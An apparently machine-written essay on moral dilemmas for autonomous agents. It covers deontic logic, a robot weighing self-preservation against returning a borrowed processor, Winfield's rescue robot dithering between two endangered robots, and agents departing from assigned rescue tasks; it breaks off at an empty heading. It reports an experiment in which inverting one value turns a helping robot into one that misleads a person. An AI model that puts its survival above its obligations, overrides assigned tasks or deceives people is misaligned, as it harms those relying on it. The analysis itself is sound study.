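# Moral dilemmas for autonomous agents: when rules, justice and self-preservation give different answers

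## What makes a choice a moral dilemma for a machine

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that selects its own actions without a person approving each one. Examples include rescue robots, self-driving cars and language models that run errands on a computer. Designers give the agent a task and often add principles that limit how it may carry out the task. These principles come from different value systems, which are sets of principles that require, permit, forbid or rank actions. One principle may forbid harming people, another may require fair shares, and another may require the agent to keep itself in working order. Usually at least one action satisfies all the principles, but sometimes none does. Engineers have begun to design agents for such cases. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila and Aha, 2026) presents agents designed to be able to depart from a user's task when a moral obligation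 arises along the way.

Philosophers use the term "moral dilemma" more strictly than people do in ordinary speech. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas*, an agent faces one when morality requires it to do each of two actions, it can do either but not both, and neither requirement overrides the other. One requirement overrides another if, in the case at hand, the agent has to obey only the first. An agent in a moral dilemma therefore does something wrong whatever it does. Most of the controversy is about the condition that neither requirement overrides the other.

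### When one duty wins and when neither does

In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates tests the idea that justice means telling the truth and returning what one has received. Suppose a man borrows weapons from a friend, and the friend then goes mad and asks for them back. Everyone in the dialogue agrees that he should not return them. The debt still counts, but the duty to protect people from harm overrides it, and the borrower can return the weapons once his friend recovers. So this is a conflict and not a dilemma. McConnell (1978), in *Moral Dilemmas and Consistency in Ethics*, gives a more everyday case in which a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives way to helping an accident victim. Philosophers call duties that can be overridden in this way prima facie duties. *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* (2025) describes them as creating a presumption that a stronger consideration can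 defeat.

Sartre (1946) gave a harder example in *Existentialism Is a Humanism*. A pupil whose brother had died in the German offensive of 1940 could leave for England to join the Free French, or stay with his mother, who lived only for him. Anything he did for her was sure to help. Fighting would serve a far larger cause, but he might wait indefinitely in a Spanish camp on the way, or end up filling in forms in an office. Sartre saw him hesitating "between two kinds of morality", and neither is plainly better.

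The student may merely lack information. If he knew that he would make a difference to the war, perhaps he ought to go, and if he knew that he would end up in an office, perhaps he ought to stay. More information would not resolve the dilemma in William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*. A guard at a Nazi camp tells Sophie that she must choose which of her two children will live, and that both will die if she refuses. She knows all she needs to know. Ranking her moral rules by importance would not help either, because the same rule requires her to save each child and a rule cannot override itself.

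Philosophers call it an epistemic conflict when an agent cannot tell which of its duties takes priority. Everyone agrees that these conflicts exist, but philosophers dispute whether there are also cases in which no duty takes priority. Sayre-McCord (2013), in *A Moral Argument Against Moral Dilemmas*, reserves the word "genuine" for situations where every option is actually wrong. McConnell warns against inferring a dilemma from ignorance. A historian with evidence for two rival hypotheses does not conclude that neither is correct, and somebody who cannot advise Sartre's student has not shown that no advice is right. Better sensors, more computing time or a question to a human operator may settle a machine's epistemic conflict, but they would not have helped Sophie.

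*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) gives a test that a program can use to detect when obligations conflict. For each obligation, the agent computes the set of actions that conform to it in the current situation. Two obligations conflict if no action belongs to both sets. In an example from *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2024), a simulated agent has one duty to wait in front of a bridge and another to rescue a drowning person. It can start the rescue only by moving down, which means not waiting, so no action satisfies both duties. If the agent has learned no priority between the duties, it picks one at random, and a "moral judge" with its own firm ranking can then send a correction.

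That test detects conflicts but can't tell which of them are dilemmas. An agent may have no priority between two duties because nobody has yet taught it which one wins, or because neither does. The judge's correction makes sense only in the first case. The bridge agent is in effect in that case, like someone facing Plato's example who has not yet heard Socrates explain which duty takes priority.

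Dilemmas also come in two types, and the difference matters a lot for rule-following programs. In an obligation dilemma, two incompatible actions are each obligatory, while in a prohibition dilemma every available action is wrong. On the usual reading, Sartre's student faces an obligation dilemma and Sophie a prohibition dilemma. Vallentyne (1992), in *Moral Dilemmas and Comparative Conceptions of Morality*, shows that whether obligation dilemmas are possible depends on what "obligatory" means. An action is weakly obligatory if no alternative to it is permissible, and strongly obligatory if it is also permissible itself. Two incompatible actions can never both be strongly obligatory, since each would have to be both permissible and impermissible. But they can both be weakly obligatory, and this happens exactly when every available action is forbidden.

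Vallentyne gives the example of a club whose rules absolutely ban breaking promises. If a member makes two promises and cannot keep both, the rules forbid every option she has, but they are still coherent. In an earlier paper, *Two types of moral dilemmas* (1989), he argued that the logical case against obligation dilemmas is much stronger than the case against prohibition dilemmas.

If a robot's rules contain enough absolute prohibitions, including one against letting people come to harm, some situation will leave it with no permitted action, not even standing still. *Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (2019) proposes a filter that passes only permissible actions to a robot. It mentions such "true moral dilemmas" but does not cover what the robot should do in one. The utilitarian principle, which tells an agent to choose the action with the best total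 results, normally avoids the problem because some action is always best, or several tie and the agent may choose any of them. This is one reason engineers find the principle attractive, though it doesn't guarantee that the answer is right.

### Two proofs that dilemmas are contradictory

Many moral philosophers, including Kant, Mill and W. D. Ross, assumed that a sound moral theory rules out genuine dilemmas. The modern case for that view uses deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission. In the notation used here, O(A) means "the agent ought to do A", C(A) means "the agent can do A" and ¬ means "not". In the bridge example, A stands for waiting and B for going down to the water.

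O(A) and O(B) can both hold without contradiction even when the agent cannot do both. Even O(A) and O(¬A) do not contradict each other, because the negation of O(A) is ¬O(A). The philosopher Ruth Marcus counted a set of rules as consistent if there is some possible world in which the agent can obey them all. The bridge agent's rules meet this condition, since in some worlds nobody falls in. Deriving a contradiction requires further principles, and opponents of dilemmas have two pairs of them.

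One proof combines "ought implies can" with agglomeration, the principle that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both:

1. O(A). The agent ought to wait.
2. O(B). The agent ought to go down to the water.
3. ¬C(A and B). It cannot do both.
4. O(A and B) → C(A and B). If it ought to do both, it can do both ("ought implies can").
5. (O(A) and O(B)) → O(A and B). Agglomeration.
6. O(A and B). From 1, 2 and 5.
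7. ¬O(A and B). From 3 and 4, and this contradicts line 6.

The other proof uses deontic consistency, the principle that the same act cannot be both obligatory and forbidden. It also uses a principle of inheritance, that whatever an obligatory act brings about is also obligatory. The sign □ means "necessarily, given how the physical world works".

1. O(A).
2. O(B).
3. ¬C(A and B).
4. □(B → ¬A). From 3: going down to the water brings it about that the agent does not wait.
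5. □(B → ¬A) → (O(B) → O(¬A)). Inheritance, applied to this case.
6. O(¬A). From 2, 4 and 5: the agent ought not to wait.
7. O(A) → ¬O(¬A). Deontic consistency.
8. ¬O(¬A). From 1 and 7, and this contradicts line 6.

In both proofs, the first three lines state that there is a dilemma. Opponents of dilemmas, such as McConnell, keep the principles and reject those lines as a set. Others go further and hold that the principles are true because of what "ought" means.

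Defenders of dilemmas must reject a premise in each proof against them. In the proof from "ought implies can", E. J. Lemmon and Roger Trigg rejected that principle, while Bernard Williams and Bas van Fraassen rejected agglomeration, the principle that an agent who ought to do each of two things ought to do both. If a principle fails only in alleged dilemmas, the two sides are at a standoff, so doubts that don't depend on dilemmas carry more weight. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collapse of Conflicts into Impossible Obligations* raises one about "ought implies can", using the example of a debtor who has run out of money but still owes the debt.

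Deontic consistency is harder to reject. It follows from the claims that whatever is obligatory is permissible and that an act is permissible exactly when it is not forbidden, both of which look like definitions. Lemmon himself conceded that without it deontic logic would have only truisms and paradoxes left. So defenders of dilemmas usually attack inheritance instead. Helping a robbery victim implies that there has been a robbery, but an obligation to help does not create an obligation to bring about a robbery. The consistency proof is harder for defenders to answer, though most of the literature concentrates on the other proof, perhaps because Williams did.

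Opponents of dilemmas must then explain what Sophie should do. Brink (1994), in *Moral conflict and its structure*, argues that when neither duty overrides the other, the only real obligation is to fulfil one or the other. This seems right for a rescuer who can reach only one of two swimmers, but less plausible for Sophie because both her options look forbidden, an objection that defenders of dilemmas raise.

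The proofs also matter to programmers, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction. A program that derives both O(A) and ¬O(A) can therefore derive a duty to do anything. An engineer can prevent this by banning conflicts or by changing the logic. *Swap Kripke models for deontic LFIs* (2025) changes the logic, using paraconsistent logics, in which a contradiction does not imply every other statement. The machine can then reason coherently despite the conflict, but these logics do not determine whether it should wait or go down to the water.

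### When the duties come from different value systems

Both proofs assume that the O in O(A) and the O in O(B) are the same, meaning that both obligations come from a single morality. This assumption is often false for a machine governed by several value systems.

Goble (2004), in *Preference Semantics for Deontic Logic Part II*, marks each "ought" with its standard, using one operator for what federal law requires and another for what the rules of a game require. If we assume for now that justice and self-preservation both issue "oughts", we can mark them the same way, and O_justice(A) and O_survival(¬A) can both be true without contradiction. Agglomeration does not apply, because no single system requires both actions. Deontic consistency means only that justice may not forbid what it requires, and it does not restrict what survival requires.

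Faroldi, Ghari and colleagues (2023), in *Impossible and Conflicting Obligations in Justification Logic*, reach a similar result by tagging every obligation with the reason behind it. If a man has promised Jones to meet him and promised Smith not to meet Jones, one reason supports meeting Jones and a different reason supports staying away. The logic rules out only a single reason that supports both. But in one version of the logic, reasons can be combined, and a combined reason supports whatever either part supports. Combining the two promises gives a single reason that supports both meeting and not meeting Jones, so the contradiction returns.

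An agent more or less has to pool its value systems when it acts, because it has one body, or one next line of output, and every value system gets the same action. Goble distinguishes two meanings of "ought" when no standard is named. The agent ought to do something according to some standard, or according to every standard. When standards conflict over A, the "some" reading yields both that the agent ought to do A and that it ought not to, while the "every" reading yields neither. John Horty's logic of reasons allows a similar choice, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Reasons as Defaults* explains. One method of deriving oughts from reasons allows conflicts, while the other admits only the oughts that every acceptable line of reasoning supports. Goble's system can also include a ranking of standards, but somebody has to supply it.

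### Permissions, requirements and goals

The three value systems are not all equally binding, and this settles many apparent dilemmas without any need to rank them.

A self-defence doctrine is the body of legal and moral rules that permit otherwise forbidden force against an attacker, within limits. It makes an exception to a deontic principle, a rule that makes an act required, permitted or forbidden because of the kind of act it is and not only because of its results. The doctrine usually grants a permission. A woman under attack may hit back, but she does no wrong if she runs away instead. In symbols, P(A) means ¬O(¬A), or no duty to refrain from A, so within one system an act cannot be both permitted and forbidden. One system can permit an act that another forbids, but the agent breaks no rule in either if it leaves the permission unused. A permission therefore cannot be one of the two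 requirements that a dilemma needs. It can become a requirement when the agent holds a role. A lifeguard has to attempt rescues that a passer-by might not have to attempt, and a security robot whose job is to protect a building's staff might likewise have to defend them.

Justice-based principles concern what people are due, such as fair shares, equal chances, respect for claims and redress for wrongs. *Republic* contains the old formula "to render to each his due". These principles are usually requirements, and an agent that ignores one wrongs a particular person, who can complain. Justice can also produce a conflict on its own, because several people can have equal claims to something that only one of them can have.

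Self-preservation is the aim of keeping oneself in existence or working order. A designer may build it in, training may produce it, or someone may claim it as a right. Ordinarily it is a goal by which an agent ranks outcomes, and an agent that fails to achieve it has lost something without doing anything wrong.

In a machine version of Plato's case, a robot runs on a borrowed processor, and the lender, who is sane in this version, wants it back. Without the processor, the robot will stop permanently. Justice requires the robot to return it, while self-preservation favors keeping it. This fails the first condition for a moral dilemma because only returning the processor is morally required. At most, the robot faces a conflict between morality and prudence, which is concern for one's own interests, and only if a robot has interests.

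The standard example of such a clash is Gyges, who in the old story would gain a throne by murdering a king. Baker, in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, thinks there is no neutral answer to what Gyges ought to do. Prudentially he ought to kill the king, but morally he ought not to, and his trouble is that he already has "too many oughts". A plain "ought", with no adjective, would give him one more to weigh. If somebody insists that he ought to follow that one above all, Baker asks which "ought" they are using. Gyges can follow his strongest desire, but that would not resolve the conflict. Similarly, a line of code that ranks justice above survival determines what the robot will do, but its programmer still needs a reason for that ranking.

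Many philosophers disagree. Copp describes a received view that moral and self-interested reasons are fundamentally alike and can combine into a verdict about what a person simply ought to do. Cases that set a trivial gain on one side against an enormous loss on the other support this view, because almost nobody doubts the answer. *The Argument from Nominal–Notable Comparisons, ‘Ought All Things Considered’, and Normative Pluralism* replies that these intuitions can be explained without a common scale, partly through a better theory of what prudence recommends. Philosophers who accept that the two kinds of reasons can be compared still disagree about which takes priority. Case, in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, cites Sarah Stroud for the view that moral obligations override self-interest, and Michael Slote and Philippa Foot for the view that strong self-interest can override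 moral reasons.

None of these positions makes the robot's choice a moral dilemma. If the two sides are comparable and one is stronger, the stronger one overrides the other. If they are not comparable, the robot has two oughts of different kinds, but only one is a moral requirement. The choice is a moral dilemma only if survival becomes a moral claim, which could plausibly happen in three ways.

The robot might have a right to continue existing, depending on the moral standing of machines. Such a right would mainly bind other people. It would give the lender a reason not to switch the robot off and might permit the robot to resist, but it would not require the robot to survive, because a holder can usually waive a right. The lender would be more likely than the robot to face a dilemma, as would a court that has to respect both the right to the property and the right to exist.

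The robot would be closer to a moral dilemma if it had a duty to itself to keep running. Returning the processor and keeping it would then each be required, and the remaining question would be whether either duty overrides the other. Nora faces this kind of conflict in Ibsen's *A Doll's House*, which Sayre-McCord counts among the classic examples, when she weighs her duties to her husband and children against "other duties equally sacred" to herself. But a robot could have such a duty only if it could be wronged, including by itself, and that is a strong claim to make about a machine.

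The most ordinary reason a robot might be morally required to preserve itself is that other people depend on it. If it is keeping a patient's breathing apparatus going, it has a moral requirement to stay in working order, whatever one thinks about machine rights. But this looks like Plato's case again, since saving a life overrides a debt and the lender can have the processor back next week. The claims balance only if the lender needs the processor at once for a patient of his own. The conflict is then between two patients. The robot's survival matters only as a means of keeping its patient alive, and would not matter if a spare machine could do the job.

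### What remains after a forced choice

People who have had to make such choices often feel guilty afterwards, and some philosophers treat this as evidence that moral dilemmas exist. Nair (2015) summarises the argument in *Moral dilemmas*. Guilt is appropriate only if one ought to have acted otherwise. In some hard cases guilt is appropriate whatever one does, so every option in those cases was wrong. McConnell objects that the argument assumes what it sets out to prove. Some painful feeling is appropriate, but it may be regret, which is appropriate whenever something good has been lost. An army medic who amputates a leg without enough anaesthetic will regret the pain she causes but rightly believe that she did nothing wrong. The objection seems sound, and the argument from guilt does not establish that there are dilemmas.

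Moral residue is whatever the losing duty leaves behind. Sayre-McCord points out that someone who rightly breaks a promise may still owe an explanation, an apology or compensation, without being to blame. Adam Smith used the word "piacular" for people in a similar position, who must make amends for harm they caused in ignorance. These obligations do not depend on having feelings, so a machine can have counterparts to them even if it feels no regret.

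The simplest counterpart is a record of which duty the agent left unmet, to whom it owed that duty, and why. The reason matters most, because the repair depends on whether another duty overrode this one, the agent could not tell which duty came first, or the rules permitted no action. A log that reads only "conflict" doesn't record which of these happened. Broersen, Dyrkolbotn and Pedersen (2016), in *Arguments, responsibilities and moral dilemmas in abductive default logic*, argue that a rule-based agent bears responsibility only where it faces a choice about how to apply its rules. On that view, the log should mark the exact step at which the rules no longer determined what the agent did, such as the bridge agent's random draw, because everything before that step is the work of whoever wrote the rules.

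The same record can help explain the decision to the person who lost out. A robot normally owns nothing, so compensation has to come from someone else, most obviously its owner, who chose to send it out with those rules. That is probably enough for a broken appointment or a damaged fence. But the philosopher Lisa Tessman argues that some moral requirements are non-negotiable, meaning that no benefit can make up for breaking them. If she is right, an owner who pays the family of a person the robot left to drown has still not made up for the failure to rescue them.

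## A rescue robot that could not choose between two people

In *Towards an Ethical Robot*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) built a small wheeled robot that could leave its route to stop another robot from driving into a hole. It succeeded every time when only one robot was in danger. They also put two robots in danger at once, a conflict much like Sophie's, though with no lives at stake. In those trials it often saved neither, although it had time to save one.

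### How the robot selects a move

The experimenters called their robot A, after Isaac Asimov, the science-fiction writer who invented the Three Laws of Robotics. The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless that conflicts with either of the others. The laws are therefore strictly ranked, with self-preservation last.

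Another robot, H, stood in for a human. H could steer around obstacles but could not detect the hole, a virtual square 60 cm wide. A tracking system gave A the position of the hole and the position and heading of H. Every half second, a module called the consequence engine simulated about 30 possible next moves, looking ten seconds ahead, and predicted what each would mean for A and for H. The experimenters explain the scoring with a simplified example, in which 0 is safe and 10 is fatal:

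| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahead left | 0 | 10 | A is safe, the human falls in |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 | Both fall in |
| Ahead right | 4 | 4 | A bumps into the human at low speed |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 | A is safe, the human falls in |

If the human is equally safe whatever A does, A makes a move that is safe for itself. Otherwise it makes the move least dangerous for the human, which here means going ahead right and causing a collision. Choosing the lowest total danger score for the two would lead to the same move, since ahead right totals 8 and the other moves total 10 or 20. But if the collision were a 7 for the robot, the total for ahead right would rise to 11, and an agent that minimised the total would let the human fall, while A would still cause the collision.

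The First Law is worded as a duty, but robot A follows it by comparing outcomes. Robohub's *How ethical is your ethical robot* quotes an assessment that such a robot can attend to one kind of moral consideration. This is a much weaker claim than saying it can choose the right action all things considered.

Vanderelst and Winfield (2017), in *An architecture for ethical robots inspired by the simulation theory of cognition*, later put all three laws into a humanoid robot and tested their order of priority. With no orders and no human at risk, the robot avoided a dangerous place. It went there when the human (played again by a robot) ordered it to, and it also approached the danger to block the human's path. When it was ordered elsewhere while the human was walking into danger, it blocked the human first and then carried out the order.

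Their program combines the laws into a single score for each action. It calculates the safety of each party as 1/(1 + e^(−10(d − 0.25))), where d is the predicted distance from the danger in metres. Safety is about 0.08 at the dangerous spot and approaches 1 far away. If an action leaves the human's safety above 0.75, which takes about 36 cm, the score depends on the robot's own safety and on whether it obeys any order. Otherwise the score is the human's safety. This method reproduced Asimov's ranking of the laws in all four tests, but it does not guarantee that ranking. Suppose the robot has been given no order, and one action leaves the human 35 cm from the danger, which the program counts as unsafe. That action scores about 0.73. Another action keeps the human well away but puts the robot on the dangerous spot, and it scores below 0.1. The program would choose the first action, which is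 worse for the human, contrary to the First Law.

### Thirty-three runs with two in danger

On its own, the 2014 robot, A, always reached its goal without falling into the hole. When H was heading for the hole, A left its route and drove into H's path. This set off H's obstacle avoidance, so H turned away, and A went back to its own route. A rescued H in every run.

Winfield (2014) explains in a blog post that the team wanted to report more than a robot that worked, so they added a second stand-in for a human, H2. They started H and H2 at equal distances from the hole, both pointing towards it. In 33 runs, robot A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times.

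As in Sophie's case, a single rule requires both rescues, so ranking the laws does not help. Read literally, the First Law may create a prohibition dilemma, because somebody comes to harm even if A makes a successful rescue. Whether it does depends on whether "inaction" covers people the robot could not have reached in time. The lower laws could break the tie if one rescue were safer for A, for example, but the experimenters made the situation as symmetrical as they could. Under the utilitarian principle, A should save both people if possible and otherwise either one. Under a justice-based principle, H and H2 have equal claims to rescue, and A may have to give them equal chances too. Self-defence doctrine does not apply, since nobody is attacking anyone. To preserve itself, A should keep clear of the hole and carry on.

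Saving neither person is acceptable only under self-preservation. A saved neither in 14 runs, so those runs went no better for H and H2 than if A had been built only to protect itself.

Winfield and his colleagues attribute the 19 successful runs to noise, so these runs don't show that A could resolve the conflict. The robots never started at exactly the same positions and times, so sometimes the engine registered danger for one of them first, and A was already on its way before the other came into consideration.

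### Why it kept switching

By 5.7 seconds into one failed run, A had detected that both robots were in danger. By 10.5 seconds, it had missed its chance to save either. It then turned back towards its goal and reached it unharmed.

The control loop explains this behaviour. Every half second the engine reads the current positions, simulates the possible moves, scores them and passes the scores to the controller. It keeps no record of what A was doing. If rescuing H scores slightly higher, A sets off towards H. Half a second later the engine starts again from new positions, and a small tracking error or a slight difference in the robots' movements can put H2 ahead. Nothing in the score favours finishing a rescue that A has already begun. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, also says that A "dithers" because it can change its decision every half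 second.

Switching targets is a problem because A is not much faster than the robots it has to catch. In ten seconds it can travel 1 m at most, while H and H2 travel 0.7 m. If they are on opposite sides of A, half a second in the wrong direction takes it 5 cm away from its target, and it needs another half second to get back. In that full second, H and H2 each move 7 cm closer to the hole. With more time, switching might do no harm. *Could we make a moral machine?* (Winfield, 2016) shows a later humanoid version that is still "indecisive" but can save both.

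Turning off the half-second refresh would create a different problem. The engine assumes that H travels in a straight line, which is only roughly true, and each refresh corrects the error by starting again from H's actual position. In slides from *Ethics for Autonomous Robots*, Winfield, Blum and Liu (2015) attribute the dithering to the lack of a lasting memory, but they describe remembering the first decision and sticking to it as "just as bad". A robot that did this would presumably keep chasing H even after H had turned away from the hole.

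### Why an agent has to pick

The team deliberately left out a tie-breaking rule because they thought ethicists, not engineers, should write it. That is a good reason for engineers not to decide whether a child comes before an adult. But A only needed a rule that made it settle on one person, and the case for such a rule doesn't depend on whose life matters more.

If A goes for H and keeps going, H is better off than if A dithers, and H2 is no worse off, because H2 falls in either way. The same is true the other way round, so neither could complain that A's commitment to a rescue left them worse off than dithering would have. This argument compares outcomes for one person at a time and does not add lives together, so people who reject the utilitarian principle can accept it too.

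Doing nothing is an option with its own outcome, so an agent that does nothing is not neutral. In the table above, standing still scores 10 for the human, the same as driving straight ahead. Delay can also remove options, as in the failed run, where A went from two possible rescues to none within about five seconds, although the engine never scored "save neither" as the best result.

The argument for picking also holds whether or not moral dilemmas exist. If Brink is right that A's only duty is to save one or the other, A can fulfil it by rescuing either person, but not by dithering. If A has a duty to save each of them, rescuing one person breaks one duty, while dithering breaks both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about Sophie, who has a compelling moral reason to choose one child because she would lose both if she refused.

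The argument works only because each rescue helps one person and makes nobody worse off than inaction would. If A could save H only by pushing H2 from safety into the hole, H2 would have an obvious complaint, and a tie in the scores would not justify the push.

Waiting can also be right when there is something to learn and enough time to learn it. Suppose A needs six seconds to reach either robot, and both will fall in after nine. It can wait up to three seconds, or six cycles of the engine, during which one of the robots might turn away or a human operator might answer a question. But waiting even that long reduces A's chance of saving both. In the three runs where it did so, it finished the first rescue quickly enough to reach the other robot. Waiting is worthwhile only if A is likely to learn something worth more than that chance, and in a perfectly symmetrical case with nobody to ask,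 it would learn nothing useful.

### Picking and choosing

The philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished choosing from picking in their paper "Picking and Choosing". An agent chooses when its action is "determined by the differences in one's preferences" (quoted in Sunstein, *Picking vs. Choosing*), and picks when it takes an option without a reason to prefer it to the others.

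Pettigrew, in *Normal Rationality*, recalls the old examples of Al-Ghazali's hungry man with two identical dates and Buridan's ass between two equally good piles of hay. An ass that could only choose for a reason, and not pick arbitrarily, would starve. The stakes of a pick can also be high. Ullmann-Margalit, in *Opting*, calls such decisions "small" only because the reasons on each side are equally balanced.

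Ullmann-Margalit (2007) argues in *Difficult Choices* that a rational agent of the standard kind never faces a choice that is difficult in principle. If the agent aims to maximise some value, only the calculation can be difficult. The 2014 robot fits this description, since it had no trouble calculating that two rescues were about equally good, but it had no way to act on a tie.

People often settle ties with a rule chosen in advance. Pettigrew gives the example of a shopper who has no preference between cans of soup but always takes the left-hand one to save time. Courts similarly acquit a defendant when the evidence is balanced, but their rule isn't arbitrary, because convicting an innocent person is worse than acquitting a guilty one. A rescue robot that always saved the person on its left would be using an arbitrary rule like the shopper's for a decision as serious as a court's. A random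 draw avoids the standing bias, but as Jon Elster points out in his Tanner Lectures, somebody still has to decide which option goes with heads, and that decision can't always be left to another lottery.

Asimov eventually gave his fictional robots this ability. A reader of Winfield's blog pointed to *The Robots of Dawn*, in which a robot facing two exactly equal harms picks one at random and sticks to it. Sticking to its choice was the part of this rule that A most needed.

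Defenders of dilemmas can fairly reply that having to pick does not make the act right. *The Concept of Picking* (Stone, 2011) argues that picking and choosing need different kinds of justification. We justify a choice by showing that the option was better, but we can justify a pick only by showing that the reasons favoured neither option and that taking either was better than taking neither. That defends A for going to H, but it does not explain why H2, whose claim was just as strong, should have been the one to fall. The robot should therefore log "picked" rather than "chosen". If it recorded that H scored 6.1 and H2 scored 6.0, a relative of H2 could reasonably conclude that the robot had rated H more worth saving, when the difference was only noise.

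Some close calls are "hard cases" rather than ties of this kind. *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) describes these as cases in which there are reasons for each option, but weighing them against each other does not settle the choice. Two patients with different illnesses and different families might present such a case. Tossing a coin between them could ignore something important, which is not a worry with two identical robots at equal distances from a hole.

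### A small repair

A could have kept its half-second refresh and stopped dithering if its program had stored one extra item, the current target. The repaired loop would work like this:

1. If A has no target and somebody is in danger, it takes the person whose rescue scores highest. If the scores are exactly equal, it draws one at random.
2. Every half second, the engine recalculates all the scores as before.
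3. A keeps its target unless the other person's score is higher by more than a set margin.
4. When the target is safe or A can no longer reach them in time, A drops the target and returns to step 1.

In the invented example below, the score is the amount of danger a rescue would remove, out of 10, and the margin is 1. Each rescue has a true score of 6 at first, and the measurements are off by up to 0.2. After two seconds, H turns away from the hole.

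| Time (seconds) | Score for H | Score for H2 | Target without memory | Target with margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 6.1 | 6.0 | H | H |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 6.1 | H2 | H |
| 1.0 | 6.1 | 5.9 | H | H |
| 1.5 | 5.8 | 6.1 | H2 | H |
| 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.0 | H2 | H2 |

Without memory, A switches three times in a second and a half. With the margin, it switches once, for a good reason. If each score can be wrong by at most e, two equal rescues can appear to differ by at most 2e, so any margin larger than 2e prevents errors alone from causing a switch. The robot can still change its first decision if circumstances change enough. Winfield says there was clearly time to save one robot in the 14 failed runs, so a robot with this rule should have saved at least one in each.

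Vanderelst and Winfield built a margin into their 2017 robot for much the same purpose. Its ethical module enforced the best action only if that action beat the next best by at least 0.2. As stated, this rule would not settle a tie between two rescues. Neither would beat the other by 0.2, so the module would enforce neither, and the robot would carry on with whatever it was doing. The robot needs to pick one rescue without requiring a margin, then apply the margin when deciding whether to switch to the other.

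Setting the margin is partly an ethical decision, because a larger margin protects better against noise but makes the robot ignore larger real differences. If another person starts walking towards the hole beside H2 while A still has time to turn, the extra person should add more than the margin to H2's score, or the robot would save one person when it could have saved two.

### One mechanism, opposite values

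The repair would help A carry out its values, but it would do the same for a robot with much worse values. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2018) showed how little has to change to produce such a robot. They imagined a person playing a shell game against a swindler, with help from a robot that can see which cup hides the ball. In the laboratory version, two humanoid robots about 60 cm tall played the person and the assistant, and two marked places on the floor served as the cups. Only the assistant knew which place was correct.

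About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of five actions. It could do nothing, walk to the left or right place, or point to the left or right place. Its program assumed that the player would go wherever it pointed. It then calculated a value between 0 and 1 for the player and another for itself, each of which rose with distance from the wrong place. A single line of code turned these into the value that the assistant maximised:

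- As a helper, it maximised the player's value. It pointed to the correct place when she was heading for the wrong one, and otherwise left her alone.
- As a competitor, it maximised its own value. It went to the correct place whatever she did, which blocked her if she was heading there too.
- As an aggressor, it maximised the player's value multiplied by −1. It pointed her to the wrong place when she was heading for the correct one, and did nothing if she was already going wrong.

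All three versions used the same code to predict what the player would do. To help her, the assistant had to predict where she was going and how she would respond to advice, and an aggressor needs the same predictions to mislead her. The competitor is closer to an agent that puts self-preservation first. It did not aim to make her lose, and it got in her way only when she wanted the same place. The same prediction system can support a robot that follows Asimov's ranking, which puts its own interests last, and a competitor programmed to pursue only its own interests.

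Vanderelst and Winfield have serious doubts about putting ethical decision-making into safety-critical robots such as driverless cars. A manufacturer could insert a bad rule, a user could change the settings, or a hacker could alter a whole fleet. Encryption or a check with a secure server would help, but they doubt that either would stop a determined attacker. In Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all* (2018), Winfield wrote that he had thought two years earlier that the benefits outweighed the risks, but was no longer sure.

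The experiment shows only that reversing one value is enough once somebody can edit the code. It did not test how hard it is to get access. Leaving out the ethical rules may not remove the danger. A driverless car has to predict where pedestrians will walk in order to avoid them, even if its program contains no ethical rules, and an attacker who reversed the penalty for hitting pedestrians could use the same predictions to make the car hit them.

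## Search-and-rescue agents that must weigh an assigned victim against others

Unlike Robot A, a rescue vehicle often has a reason to prefer one person in danger to another, because somebody has sent it to fetch a particular person. It may then come across someone else on the way. Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Paola Rizzo simulated five agents in this position. All five use the same planner, which breaks a rescue into single moves, pickups and drop-offs. They differ only in when they may change the resulting plan.

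The simulated world is a grid with a rescue vehicle, several victims and a safe haven. The vehicle can carry two people. The user names one victim, and the task succeeds if the vehicle picks that person up before a deadline and delivers them to the haven. Some cells contain hazards, such as fire or flooding. The vehicle can enter them, but each entry counts as breaking a rule.

### When each agent may depart from the order

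Three of the agents use a utility formula to decide whether to pick up somebody else:

U = 100 × rescued + 50 × carrying − 100 × dead − hazard exposure − time

"Rescued" is the number of people delivered to the haven, and "carrying" is the number on board. When the vehicle has a free seat and passes near a waiting victim, the agent compares its current state, s, with s′, the state it would be in just after picking that victim up.

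In the study's running example, the user assigns the agent to rescue John. Sheila and Max are also waiting, but the agent doesn't have time to fetch Sheila first and still reach John.

| Agent | When it changes its plan | What it does in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | Never | Drives straight towards John, through hazards |
| Utilitarian | U(s′) > U(s) | Sets out for John, diverts through hazards to Sheila, and John's deadline passes |
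| Deontic | A different next step would better respect the hazard rule | Drives round the hazards and rescues John |
| Combined | The pickup is allowed, and U(s′) > U(s) | Diverts to Sheila by a hazard-free route, and John's deadline passes |
| Dutiful | The pickup is allowed, U(s′) > U(s), and it can still complete the assigned rescue | Passes Sheila by, rescues John, then picks up Max |

A pickup is "allowed" if the victim is not in a hazard zone. As formally stated, the utilitarian rule also excludes victims in hazard zones, so the utilitarian and combined agents consider the same victims and differ in their routes.

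The utilitarian agent loses John because it calculates utility only up to the next pickup. Suppose Sheila is four hazard-free steps away. Picking her up adds 50 for carrying and subtracts 4 for time, so utility rises by 46 and the agent diverts. John is still alive then, so his death doesn't enter the comparison. If the agent applied the formula to the end of the mission, saving Sheila and losing John would score 100 − 100 = 0, as would saving John and losing Sheila, before accounting for differences in travel time and hazard exposure. The example therefore counts against short-sighted calculation more than against the utilitarian principle.

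The dutiful agent is also limited to one extra rescue per mission. The combined agent has no such limit and could fill both seats before it reaches John. Comparing the two agents therefore tests the check on John's deadline and the cap on extra rescues at the same time.

### Why obeying the hazard rule helped in only one condition

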